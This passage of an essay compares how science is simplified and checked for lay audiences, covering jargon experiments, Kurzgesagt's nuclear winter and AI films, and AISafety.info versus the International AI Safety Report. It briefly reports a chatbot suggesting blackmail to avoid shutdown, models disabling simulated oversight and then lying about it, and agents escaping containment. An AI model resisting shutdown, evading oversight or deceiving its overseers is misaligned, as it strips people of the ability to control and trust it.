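Chemistry World doubted the 2017 result because 73 people is a small sample and many findings in psychology have failed to replicate. A small study reaches statistical significance only if it finds a fairly large difference, so published results from small samples tend to overstate the effect. Scharrer's designs partly made up for the small samples by having each person read several texts, which let the researchers compare the same person's responses to different texts.

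*Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023) is the largest direct test of whether easy texts earn more trust. In it, 1,467 lay readers each read four short research summaries, which varied in how easy they were and, separately, in how scientific their style was. Easiness made no difference to how trustworthy readers found the text or its author, while a more scientific style increased trust in both. Salzmann and colleagues describe earlier research in which references and details of methods had a similar effect.

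This result conflicts with the one from the animated videos. Salzmann and colleagues suggest that cartoons make any study look less scientific, so ease matters more. But that explanation is only a guess, because their scientific videos also had more complex images and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

*Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) tested more of the original claim. In the study, 1,192 people read a text with varying amounts of jargon and were then measured on agreement, certainty and the wish to consult an expert. The study did not reproduce the harmful effects of avoiding jargon, and readers thought an author who avoided it had more integrity and goodwill. Fluency helped explain the credibility ratings, but readers' judgments about their own thinking did not help explain them. This fits better with the idea that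 text seems truer when it reads easily than with the idea that readers misjudge the subject.

Other experiments support parts of the easiness effect. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) studied 650 people in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*. They found that jargon made texts about new technologies harder to process, which led readers to resist the message and see the technologies as riskier. By contrast, Lux, Schnep and colleagues, in *EASP Seedcorn Grant Report*, found no overall difference in trust between a complex scientific statement and a simple one. Complex wording lowered trust only among people strongly inclined to believe in conspiracies, who felt excluded by it.

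Jargon can create false impressions too. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. Readers were more satisfied with a circular answer ("because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light") when the researchers added colliding "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves", although these terms did not explain the sparks.

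When an explanation had a gap, readers assumed that the jargon filled it, even when the technical words were invented. When an explanation was already complete, adding jargon did not make it more satisfying, and replacing plain words with jargon made it less satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo also found in several experiments that jargon made people more willing to defer to experts. This agrees with Scharrer's results on the wish to consult an expert, but not with the results of Fick and colleagues.

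On balance, there is better evidence that easy wording can help persuade people than that it makes them overconfident. Neither effect appears reliably enough for a writer to count on it with a new subject or audience.

### The climate experiment and prior beliefs

Most of Scharrer's earlier experiments used claims that readers had no opinion about, which is unrealistic for a subject like climate change. The 2021 study tested 43 German students who strongly believed that humans were the main cause of current warming and rejected natural causes. Each student read four texts of about 240 words. Two attributed warming to human activities (methane emissions or forest clearing), and two attributed it to natural changes in the sun's activity or the Earth's orbit. One text in each pair was easy and the other was difficult.

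On average across both pairs, readers agreed more with the easy texts (4.40 against 3.87 on a seven-point scale), rated the author as more credible (4.33 against 3.49) and trusted their own judgment more (3.95 against 3.28). Their wish to consult an expert was weaker (4.28 against 4.63).

These differences came from the texts that fitted the students' beliefs. When a text blamed the sun or the Earth's orbit, easy wording had no detectable effect on any of these measures. For agreement, the evidence that the effect of easy wording depended on belief fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066), and Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect.

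The researchers also asked the students to explain their judgments in a letter to an imaginary friend. About a third of those who had read a difficult text mentioned how hard it was, while only a few who had read an easy text mentioned how clear it was. Readers may therefore be unaware that easy wording has influenced them.

Plain wording did not persuade these students to accept a false account of global warming, but none of them already favored that account. If the pattern holds for other people, an easy text blaming the sun would be most persuasive to readers who already doubted that humans were responsible.

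### What follows for catastrophic risks

Only two of the studies described here, the 2021 experiment on climate change and one on COVID-19, clearly tested texts about a global catastrophic risk. Salzmann and colleagues list the 2012 paper under both climate policy and medicine. The 2021 texts were about the causes of warming, not how severe or likely its worst effects might be. Most of the other experiments used health claims, psychology, new technologies or everyday phenomena. None of the studies set out to test explanations of nuclear war, asteroid impacts, disasters caused by AI or human extinction.

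For *Don't dumb it down*, Shulman and Bullock (2020) ran the COVID-19 experiment between March 24 and April 4, 2020, when most American states were in the early stages of lockdown. They gave 393 people information about the virus, flood risk or federal emergency policy, with either 20 technical terms or simpler wording in the main passage. Jargon made the flood and policy texts harder to read, which made them less persuasive. It had no such effect for COVID-19. Shulman and Bullock attribute this to people making an effort to understand a danger they consider urgent. Participants may instead have already learned many of the terms from the news.

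Their figures also show that jargon had two opposing effects on credibility. By making the flood text harder to read, it lowered credibility by an estimated 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. But across the three topics, jargon raised credibility by 0.35 points when the researchers held ease of reading constant. Together, these estimates imply that jargon slightly increased the flood text's credibility. The advice to use technical language in a crisis is therefore based on only part of jargon's effect.

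Few readers feel any urgency about a possible supervolcano eruption or asteroid impact, which makes these risks more like the flood than the pandemic. A difficult text could easily make these readers stop reading. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* reports an experiment in which readers could see a definition by moving the mouse over a technical term. The definitions did not make the text feel easier.

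If plain wording does increase trust, it helps readers when the simplified text is right and harms them when it is wrong. Chemistry World suggested that a little overconfidence might not matter as long as popular science leads readers to the same verdict as experts. But readers cannot tell from how easy a text is to read whether it leaves out something important. Someone who judges by ease will prefer "Volcanic eruptions destroy harvests" to the disputed one-in-five estimate behind it.

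A general reader of a text about catastrophic risks is less likely to discover a mistake than someone reading about the health effects of chillies, who can ask a doctor or measure her own blood pressure. Warnings to readers have only partly worked, so most of the responsibility for accuracy falls on the writer and whoever checks the text before publication.

Wanting to consult an expert is also a questionable measure of good judgment when experts disagree. Scharrer's 2017 paper takes the position that experts are the best judges of scientific claims. Neylon, in *Transmission and mediation of knowledge*, objects that the debate over the paper confuses knowing about a subject with having the authority to decide. On catastrophic risks, a more practical problem is that a reader's impression can depend on which expert she consults. In 1986, Carl Sagan and Edward Teller would have given her opposite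 impressions of nuclear winter, and an article describing their dispute would have served her better than consulting either one.

Admitting uncertainty may have little effect on the trust that plain wording earns. *Time for an update* (Schreiner and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which adding numerical ranges and verbal explanations to news-style texts had only a small effect on trust. In another, stating uncertainty in news articles about climate change did not alter readers' decisions about climate-friendly behavior. Neither study concerned human extinction, but they give writers who worry about losing trust little reason to leave out a range.

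A writer could also ask readers a question that they can answer only if they have understood the explanation. After an article on asteroids, the question might be why the chance of an impact can rise before it falls to zero. People became less satisfied with circular explanations that contained jargon when Cruz and Lombrozo asked them a question of this kind or had them write their own explanation. Cruz and Lombrozo tested these exercises on explanations that seemed better than they were because of jargon, so someone would still need to test whether they help readers of plain texts.

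## Kurzgesagt and the evidence on checking before publication

Kurzgesagt, German for "in a nutshell", is a studio that makes animated science videos for YouTube, including several about global catastrophes. On its page for sponsors, *Let's create together!*, the studio claims an audience of more than 25 million people in nine languages and promises that experts double-check every video. It has also explained how it checks scripts, admitted two failures and published its sources, so outsiders can judge how the checks work on a subject like nuclear winter.

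### How Kurzgesagt checks a script

The studio described its process in a 2019 film, *Can You Trust Kurzgesagt Videos?*, and on its website, in Kurzgesagt's *Our video process*.

1. Writers read books and research papers and look for a story worth telling.
2. They send the first readable version to experts and ask for corrections. Many scripts die at this stage because an expert finds a flaw or points to research that contradicts the idea.
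3. They rewrite the script, which can take about a dozen drafts.
4. They do more research and show the script to experts again, ideally different ones.
5. They publish a source sheet, which pairs lines from the script with quotations from the studies behind them.

The early review is valuable because the writers can still abandon the idea. Experts who saw only the final draft could correct sentences, but changing the story would be much harder.

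According to Kurzgesagt's October 2025 film *AI Slop Is Killing Our Channel*, two or three people check each script in depth, one to three outside experts comment on it, and checking the facts and compiling the sources takes around 100 hours per video. In a 2020 film, Kurzgesagt put total production time at 1,200 hours or more per video, mostly for illustration and animation. If both figures still hold, checking accounts for at most a twelfth of the work.

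Some of the checkers are freelancers. Kreuzer, a physicist, says on his website that the studio sends him a script with specific instructions, such as to check a calculation or to say whether the principle on page 8 is correct. This is a good way to find false statements, but a checker focused on specific points may not notice that the script as a whole leaves out a dispute.

In an example from the 2025 film, the studio used AI tools to research a script, and its checkers could trace the origin of more than 80% of the information the tools supplied. The outside experts it then consulted questioned exactly the facts that the checkers had been unable to trace. The example combines several projects into one fictional video about brown dwarfs, objects between planets and stars in size, so it illustrates the checking process but doesn't measure how well that process works.

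### Two deleted films

In the 2019 film, Kurzgesagt named two older videos that did not meet its standards and said it had deleted them. The videos had a combined 31 million views by then, according to Clearer Thinking (2019).

One Kurzgesagt video was about the 2015 European refugee crisis. The studio wrote the script on a Sunday afternoon and finished the animation within a week. It later regretted insulting people and dismissing their concerns, though it still believed that European countries had been right to help.

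The other film presented addiction as purely psychological and a result of a person's life circumstances. It relied on a single source that had been heavily criticized, and the studio had not consulted scientists. Kurzgesagt concluded that it should not have presented one side of a dispute as the truth, though it did not call the theory wrong, because some addiction professionals hold it. Consulting an expert might not have prevented this, since one who shared the theory could have approved every sentence.

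### Simplifying on purpose

In December 2021 the studio opened another film by telling viewers that it lies to them in every video. The film is called *And We'll Do it Again* on YouTube and *Behind the Lies* on the studio's website. By "lies" the studio means "lies to children", useful simplifications that a learner can later replace with something more accurate. For example, children first learn that the Earth is a sphere and later that it is not quite one.

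According to the film, simplifying can make science look more definite than it is, and a very engaging story can give viewers an illusion of deep knowledge. This illusion is much like the overconfidence studied in the easiness experiments.

A lie to children does little harm if a later lesson corrects it. But few people who watch a ten-minute film about nuclear winter will go on to study the atmosphere, so they may never learn what the film left out. The studio says it documents its simplifications in the source sheets. It also asks in the film what to do when experts disagree or results have large margins of error, but says only that there is no single best solution and that it weighs the options each time.

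The studio made the film with TRESCA, an EU-funded research project on trust in science communication. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *TRESCA project collaborates with YouTube channel that’s lying to 17 million people* reports the project's experiments on a Kurzgesagt video about climate change. Small changes to the narration had little effect on viewers' judgments, which depended more on how well produced the video seemed and what they thought its makers intended. If that is generally true, viewers are unlikely to trust a polished film less because it leaves out a qualification.

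### A nuclear winter film and its sources

*What Happens AFTER Nuclear War?* came out in February 2024. Its source sheet, Kurzgesagt's *Sources and further reading*, reproduces much of the script, with notes and quotations from research.

The script is more careful in some ways than Carl Sagan's 1983 article in *Parade*, which described one main war. The script covers three wars of increasing size, in which up to 250 million, up to 2 billion and about 5 billion people starve, and calls the largest the worst case. The narrator says the severity of a nuclear winter is "still an active area of research" and depends on how much burns.

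The sheet also shows where the script lost detail.

| Script | Source sheet |
|---|---|
| Humanity has only "a few weeks' supply" of food | Two publications, from 1986 and 2009, put world grain stocks at about two months |
| A war with hundreds of weapons would starve up to 2 billion people "within a year" | The deaths occur in the second year |
| The effects on the climate last "at most a decade or so" | Temperature and rainfall return roughly to normal after 10 to 12 years and take a few more to recover fully |
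| The largest war is between NATO and Russia, "or China" | The United States attacks both Russia and China, and Russia also attacks India, Pakistan and Japan |
| About 5 billion people would starve | The estimate assumes that food trade stops and that people eat half of what would otherwise feed livestock |

Most of these changes are small. The script is inconsistent about how long the effects last, since a later line gives the climate's recovery time as "at least a decade". The change to the war scenario is more serious. The scenario in the underlying study involves 4,400 warheads, including 1,100 that the United States fires at China. Without that attack the total would be 3,300, so the film's death toll comes from a larger war than the one the narrator describes.

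According to another line, temperatures in the middle latitudes would stay below freezing for several years in the worst case. The study quoted in the sheet as support did find freezing summers across much of this region. But it also reported growing seasons of less than 100 days in the most productive American farmland, compared with less than 50 days in much of the country's interior. This suggests some of the best farmland would still have weeks without frost.

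The most important omission is the disagreement among researchers about nuclear winter. The sheet's reading list includes two papers by Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, with a note that these researchers consider a regional nuclear war unlikely to cause a nuclear winter, but none of the script lines in the sheet mentions their work. In its notes, the studio writes that the studies agree on the overall conclusion, "a drastic or less drastic influence on the climate", which is vague enough to cover almost any result.

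The choice of reviewers may help explain the omission. The studio thanks three experts: Matt Caplan of Illinois State University, Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and Lili Xia of Rutgers University. Toon co-wrote the 1983 nuclear winter paper and worked on several of the studies cited in the sheet. Xia led the study that produced the famine estimates. Few people could judge better than Toon and Xia whether the film described their research correctly, but one of the Los Alamos scientists would have been more likely to object that the film described only one side.

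Mentioning the dispute would have taken little space. "Some scientists think far less soot would reach the stratosphere" is ten words, and the studio's scripts are usually about 1,300 words long.

### Fact-checking at science magazines

Few science publications check their articles as thoroughly as Kurzgesagt says it checks its scripts. *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018), written for a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is based on 301 survey responses and 91 interviews with editors, journalists, fact-checkers and teachers of journalism.

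They distinguish two main systems of fact-checking. In the magazine model, someone who did not work on the article compares every claim with the writer's sources and may interview people again. In the newspaper model, the writer is responsible for the facts, while editors question claims that look doubtful. This "sniff test", as some editors called it, can catch a claim that sounds wrong but will probably miss a plausible mistake.

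Only 34% of the outlets assigned checking to dedicated fact-checkers. Another 15% relied on copy editors, and most of the rest left it to writers and other editors. Print and digital publications were about equally likely to have a formal check (66% and 68%), but long features usually got more attention than short news items.

*Discover* magazine set a target of 25 hours for checking a 3,100-word feature, or about 124 words an hour. Kurzgesagt's 100 hours for a 1,300-word script come to 13 words an hour. The comparison overstates how much more time the studio spends on checking, because its figure includes compiling the sources, which a magazine writer does before the check begins.

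Money was the most common reason for doing less fact-checking. Fact-checkers earned about $28 to $34 an hour on average, so the check on the *Discover* feature would cost roughly $700 to $860. One editor said everyone at the site wanted a full-time fact-checker, but the company first wanted clearer evidence that the job would bring in money. The Knight Science Journalism Program, which coordinated the study, suggested that small publications could share fact-checkers through a cooperative.

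Most of the fact-checkers (87%) had no science degree, and more than half of the outlets gave their fact-checkers no training. A science degree might help a fact-checker notice that a source is unusual or that an important condition is missing, though they don't need one to compare a sentence with its source.

The survey describes how publications check their work, based on editors' accounts of their own practices. Only 79 of the 247 outlets on the researchers' list took part. Several interviewees had seen fact-checkers catch mistakes by experienced writers, but the researchers did not compare error rates in checked and unchecked articles, so the survey can't show how many errors the checks prevent.

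Some digital editors treat corrections after publication as part of the process, because they can change an online article at any time. Borel and colleagues cite a 2007 study of ten daily newspapers that found 97% of errors went uncorrected.

### Letting scientists read drafts

Scientists and journalists have long argued about whether researchers should read articles about their work before publication. Nieman Lab quotes both sides of an exchange from 2011. Ananyo Bhattacharya, then chief online editor of *Nature*, argued that scientists have an interest in how the media portray their work because coverage can affect their reputations and grants. He concluded that journalists have to be independent and be seen to be independent. Petroc Sumner, Frederic Boy and Chris Chambers, three British scientists, replied that inaccuracy harms public trust far more than a lack of independence does.

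A neuroscientist revived the argument in 2018 by asking about it on Twitter. Undark's *Scientists and Journalists Square Off Over Covering Science and 'Getting it Right'* reports that more than 4,600 people responded and 79% thought scientists should be allowed to review an article. Most who voted for review were scientists, so the result is weak evidence of what journalists or readers want.

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni told Undark that people easily believe they understand a subject well enough to avoid serious mistakes, even when the details would prove them wrong. The journalist Erin Biba called sending the story to a source "an easy way out" for reporters, who should check the facts themselves. The climate scientist Matthew Huber wanted scientists to be able to review articles but not to have final authority over them.

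Huber's distinction removes part of the conflict, because a writer can ask for comments and still reject them. Sources may still press for changes unrelated to accuracy. A writer who commented on Undark's article described scientists who wanted technical terms put back, although they admitted that the plain wording was not inaccurate but "just sounds weird". Another source asked the same writer to insert a whole paragraph from a press release.

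Publications have different rules on sharing unpublished material with sources. In the MIT study, 19 editors said they did not allow it, while others allowed excerpts or, in a few cases, whole articles. Editors at The Washington Post and *Discover* told Undark that reporters may not share text, but Borel and colleagues list both as sometimes allowing it for short or technical passages.

Many fact-checkers instead summarize a passage for the scientist and ask whether it is right. This protects the writer's independence, but the scientist never sees the article's wording. If the summary includes a condition that the article leaves out, the scientist will approve a claim that the article does not make.

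Scientists who read every word may still let exaggeration through. In a 2014 *BMJ* study of 462 press releases about health research from leading British universities, Sumner, Boy, Chambers and colleagues found that 40% gave more direct advice than the journal articles and 33% made stronger causal claims. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did so too, compared with 18% when it did not.

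This shows that exaggeration often appears before a journalist is involved, in press releases that scientists have usually had a chance to correct. It doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since everyone who writes about certain findings may be inclined to exaggerate them.

### A seven-minute lesson for journalists

Training can prevent some mistakes before a draft is checked. *Improving science literacy in the newsroom* (Berger, Kerkhof and Noske, 2026) describes an experiment with 260 German journalists that tested a short educational video. The video explained what to look for when reporting on a study: who funded it, who took part, what the statistics mean, whether the results support a causal claim, and whether illustrations and graphs are misleading.

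According to *Improving scientific accuracy in journalism*, EurekAlert!'s press release about the experiment, 130 journalists watched the roughly seven-minute video and the other 130 did not. The journalists then wrote headlines for stories about scientific studies that are especially easy to misinterpret. The researchers judged 64% of the headlines correct in the group that had watched the video and 36% in the other group. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance alone (p < 0.001).

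Journalists who had watched the video were also more skeptical of existing articles and flagged more potential mistakes in them. They may have found more real errors, but they may also have raised more false alarms because they had just learned what can go wrong.

In an exploratory follow-up, Berger and colleagues examined 268 real articles and found signs that the trained journalists made fewer factual mistakes in their own work. This evidence is weaker than the headline test, but it addresses a more important question, whether the effect of the training lasts once journalists are back at work.

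The effect on headlines is impressive for a short, cheap lesson, and Berger and colleagues recommend that news organizations and journalism schools adopt similar training. But the trained group still got more than a third of these difficult headlines wrong, so training can't replace a later check. The lesson was also about reporting single studies, whereas someone writing about nuclear winter has to compare the work of research groups that reach different conclusions.

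A headline can also mislead even if it has a basis in the source. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a video by Drew Spartz about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until Spartz used a detail from the research paper to change "blackmail" to "murder" in the title. It then reached 10 million views.

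### Who chooses the reviewers and who pays

Kurzgesagt earns most of its money from its audience, and says its shop pays for around 60% of the YouTube channel. It also accepts sponsorship and grants, and invites organizations that want to "raise awareness for a certain topic" to work with it.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, supported the nuclear winter film. The film's source sheet recommends further reading and groups to which viewers can donate, and credits these links to the funder's network of experts. The links include the two Los Alamos papers, dissenting research that the script lines in the sheet leave out. Since people connected with the sponsor pointed readers to these papers, sponsorship alone is a poor explanation for the omission.

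The same funder has more ties to Kurzgesagt's *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* (2024). In the source sheet, Kurzgesagt discloses that Open Philanthropy sponsors the channel and supports several of the organizations whose work the film used, including OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute. It adds that the funder had no influence on the film's content. The narrator names a different sponsor, the learning site Brilliant, and does not mention Open Philanthropy.

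Three people reviewed the AI script: Jonathan Richard Schwarz, an AI researcher at Harvard; Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later led the forecast AI 2027; and Robert Miles, a doctoral student known for his own videos about the dangers of AI. Kokotajlo and Miles know the arguments for concern well, but a skeptic would have been more likely to notice a missing counterargument. A funder can also affect what the public hears without editing a script, by paying for research and films on subjects it considers important.

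The sponsor had a more direct interest in an episode about AI on SciShow, the science channel of the author and video maker Hank Green. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns about the danger of superintelligent AI, paid for the episode, which reached 1.8 million views. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026. The group therefore gained a much larger audience and some of the trust that viewers already had in SciShow.

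Other campaigners use the same approach. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to produce material on AI safety and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in California required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, though this could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

One critic of the SciShow episode argued in a video that its comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was factually wrong. The critic also argued that ControlAI's emphasis on hypothetical extinction distracts people from existing harms such as disinformation and from holding AI companies accountable.

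Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wanted to show viewers a variety of views on AI. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI companies' hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders and with a coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. He said he leaned toward thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us". His answer makes it less likely that he was just repeating the sponsor's opinion, but it does not address whether the atomic comparison was accurate.

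The interviews also appeared on a different channel, so many people who watched the sponsored episode may not have seen them. A fact-checker could examine the comparison with the Manhattan Project but could not settle how much attention extinction deserves compared with disinformation. A channel that accepts money from a campaign group can at least ask one of the group's well-informed critics to read the script before animation begins.

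## Two references on AI risk: AISafety.info and the International AI Safety Report

Kurzgesagt's experts comment on a script while the studio can still abandon it. A website is easier to change than a finished video, so AISafety.info, a volunteer project about existential risk from AI, publishes its answers first and asks readers to report mistakes. The government-backed International AI Safety Report goes through several rounds of expert review before publication. Both references are for people outside the field, though the report is mainly for policymakers.

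### Answers that anyone can correct

Rob Miles, who also reviewed Kurzgesagt's script about AI, founded AISafety.info as Stampy's AI Safety Info. Volunteers built the site, and a small team of paid editors improved and expanded its answers during two "distillation fellowships". According to the October 2023 launch post, *Stampy’s AI Safety Info soft launch*, the site had 280 answers and hundreds more in draft.

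The AISafety.info team asked first for reports of factual and logical mistakes, then for missing information and unclear passages. An edit button beside each answer opens its source Google document, where anyone can leave comments for the editors. Readers could also request an answer to any question about AI safety, however basic, according to *Stampy's AI Safety Info New Distillations* (2023).

The editing has made some pages more careful. In October 2024, AISafety.info described its subject as dangers from systems "likely to be created in the future". The site's *What is this site about?*, from June 2026, drops that forecast and adds that many smaller risks also matter.

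On the site, a reader can start with an answer of about 200 words, open related questions below it and hover over technical terms for definitions. A numbered introductory series sets out the whole argument in longer articles. These different levels of detail let a beginner and a computer scientist use the same site, but a condition or objection may be on a page the reader never opens.

After the launch, a visitor with no expertise in AI tested the top layer. The introduction first described AI systems as increasingly capable, and the visitor asked, "Capable of what?" The sentence contained no difficult words, but it left a gap. The team replied that it had to balance gaps in an argument against excessive length, and that this page could use a little more explanation. Another reader found that opening several questions cluttered the screen and made it hard to see how they were related.

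The site has since grown to more than 300 articles, according to its page *What are some other introductions to AI safety*. In April 2026 it had advanced sections on predictions, technical research and governance, and a chatbot with a warning that it can be inaccurate.

### How the chatbot finds its answers

The team launched the chatbot, also called Stampy, as a prototype in December 2023. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives relevant documents along with the question. The launch post, *AI Safety Chatbot*, describes the steps.

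1. The team collects books, research papers and blog posts about AI safety, and software splits them into short passages.
2. When someone asks a question, the software searches for the passages closest to it in meaning.
3. The software gives these passages to a language model, with instructions on how to structure the answer and cite sources.
4. The model writes a summary with links to the original documents.

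Users could choose among three levels of difficulty. All three used the same passages, and only the instructions to the model changed.

At first the model wrote every initial answer, and the chatbot offered human-written answers only as follow-ups. The team later reversed this. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot now generates text only when there is no human-written answer. When there is one, readers see that answer, which people can correct.

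The team admits that the chatbot sometimes makes things up and suggests checking the sources "when in doubt". But a reader who doesn't notice a mistake has no reason to doubt the answer. A link shows only where a passage came from, and the summary may still have dropped a condition. Language models also often make research findings sound more general than they are. Nobody checks a generated answer before the user reads it. The sources can also be old. One user complained that the collection had not been updated, although the team had planned automatic updates.

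### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the report after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) named the IPCC as the report's inspiration. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026.

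The introduction to the International AI Safety Report gives the size of the writing team as over 100 experts, but this includes an advisory panel whose members gave only technical feedback. Elsewhere, the writing team is described as having just over 30 members. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated the panel members. The United States was represented on the 2025 panel, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), but it is not among the countries listed in the 2026 edition, which include China. Even so, many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities.

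Outside specialists review early drafts. Senior advisers, the panel, and representatives of companies and civil society then review a combined draft. The 18 companies that took part in 2026 included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products the report assesses. The writers decide which comments to accept.

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a secretariat collects the panel's comments and Bengio tries to reach a consensus. If he can't, he makes the final decision. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The government wrote these procedures for the first report, but in July 2025 its *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice still mentioned the right to record dissent.

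The rules also require writers to explain where and why experts disagree, and to acknowledge the limits of the evidence. In the 2026 section on loss of control, the writers do this in ordinary sentences, without a defined scale like the IPCC's likelihood terms. For example, they report that models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but specify that this happened in a laboratory after researchers told the models to reach a goal "at all costs". They also include a passage on gaps in the evidence.

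For readers with less time, the report has a three-page executive summary, boxes of key information and a glossary. The UK government's page for the first edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), also offered the summary in Arabic. These shorter versions are for policymakers, so they are not necessarily easy for lay readers.

### Could people lose control of AI?

The site and the report both discuss whether AI could escape human control. AISafety.info's introductory article *AI can win a conflict against us* is about 500 words long. The report's executive summary has a 76-word entry on the subject, and the full section takes up eight pages.

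| | AISafety.info's article | Report's executive summary | Report's full section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | A superintelligence "could win against us" | "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" | Current systems pose no immediate risk; future ones might |
| Scope | One AI far more intelligent than humans | AI that nobody controls, with "no clear path" to regaining control | AI that undermines control; excludes gradual over-reliance on AI |
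| Likelihood | The AI "may well" find a winning plan | None given for future systems | "Uncertain" |
| Conditions | The AI is misaligned and capable enough | Capabilities only | Capabilities, a tendency to misuse them, and an environment that allows it |
| Disagreement | A footnote on scenarios with several AIs | Not mentioned | "Experts disagree", with references for both sides |

The two main claims are compatible, though they sound contradictory, because AISafety.info's article is about an imagined future AI and the summary's claim is about the systems of 2025. The article gives no probability that anyone will build a superintelligence or that it will be misaligned, with goals that conflict with human ones. Its "may well" applies only if both happen, and a reader who forgets that "if" could take the phrase as the overall chance of an AI takeover.

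The editors have made these conditions clearer. The 2025 version of the article, which AISafety.info posted on the forum LessWrong, began with "an AI" that wanted to control the world. The June 2026 version begins with "a misaligned AI" and limits the conclusion to "strongly superhuman intelligence". It also calls that conclusion "pretty clear", which the earlier version did not.

To support the claim, the article compares superintelligent AI to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. An amateur can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. The comparison explains well why someone might expect to lose without knowing how. But even Carlsen could lose if he started with only a king and a few pawns. Bengio and colleagues treat an AI's starting position as a separate condition, which depends on what systems it can reach, how important those systems are and what it has permission to do.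 AISafety.info's article lists ways an AI might gain access, such as hacking or paying people, but does not discuss how well restrictions might work. The site's shorter answer, *Why would misaligned AI pose a threat that we can’t deal with?*, mentions limiting where AI is used but dismisses the idea as having "deep problems".

The site and the report also define the outcome differently. AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic* describes an AI takeover as permanent. Bengio and colleagues also count cases in which regaining control would be possible but extremely costly. Combining a probability based on the report's definition with the site's description of permanent control would overstate the danger.

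AISafety.info's article is much easier to read than the report's summary entry. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates a US school grade from the length of words and sentences, puts the article's first two paragraphs at about grade 7 and the summary entry at about grade 16, the end of a university degree. The summary's sentences average 25 words, more than twice as many as the article's. The samples are short, and the formula can't detect a gap in the explanation, like the one that prompts the question "Capable of what?", but a nine-grade difference is large.

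Both short texts leave out the main disagreement. Bengio and colleagues explain it only in the full section, and AISafety.info covers it in *Experts are highly concerned*, a later article in its introductory series. The April 2025 version of that article quoted several probabilities for different outcomes.

| Who gave the figure | Probability | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
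| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 10–20% | Robots annihilating humanity, within 5 to 10 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20%, adjusted from over 50% because others disagree | Existential risk from AI |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI turning "catastrophic" |
| Survey of specialists | 30% (median) | Existential disaster from misaligned AI |

Readers can't average these numbers or treat them as estimates of the same event. The survey also covered people who specialize in AI alignment or existential risk, and someone who considers the danger negligible is unlikely to choose that career. The article identifies the group but doesn't warn about this bias. Its one sentence on the other side names the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng as skeptics but doesn't give their reasons. The report's full section explains that some skeptics expect AI will never have the necessary capabilities, while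 others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behavior in time.

A short answer could include the dispute: "Experts disagree about whether future AI systems could escape human control for good. Some think this could end in human extinction. Others expect that AI will never be capable enough, or that monitoring will catch the danger in time." That is 39 words, about half the length of the report's summary entry.

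### Speed, breadth and caution

AISafety.info's main advantage is that its editors can correct an answer on the day someone reports a mistake. This still depends on someone doing the work, and the chatbot's source collection has been neglected. The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl acknowledged in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one edition a year was too slow. They released a first update that month, and a second followed in November, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025).

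The report's statements about current systems go out of date fastest. One of its headings describes long-term autonomous operation as "not yet feasible", but the same passage reports that the length of task AI agents can handle had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate it more than triples in a year. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, describes AI agents that had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks without being told to. Escaping a test environment is less serious than the lasting loss of control the report defines, but someone who read only the February edition would not know that agents had done this outside a laboratory exercise.

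The International AI Safety Report draws on a wider range of expertise than AISafety.info. Its contributors include economists, legal scholars and social scientists, as well as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. AISafety.info's launch post asked for comments from users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a regular subject. They can catch technical mistakes that a general editor would miss, but they are less likely to question why the site takes the danger so seriously.

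AISafety.info's stated policy is to reflect the views of AI safety researchers and to represent the major positions when they disagree. A similar policy would be reasonable for radon, but whether the specialists are right to be so worried about AI is itself disputed, and a fair summary of their opinions can't answer that question. The report also has this problem, because Bengio, who is publicly alarmed about AI, appoints the writers and approves the final wording. But its rules at least require the writers to describe disagreement in the wider expert community.

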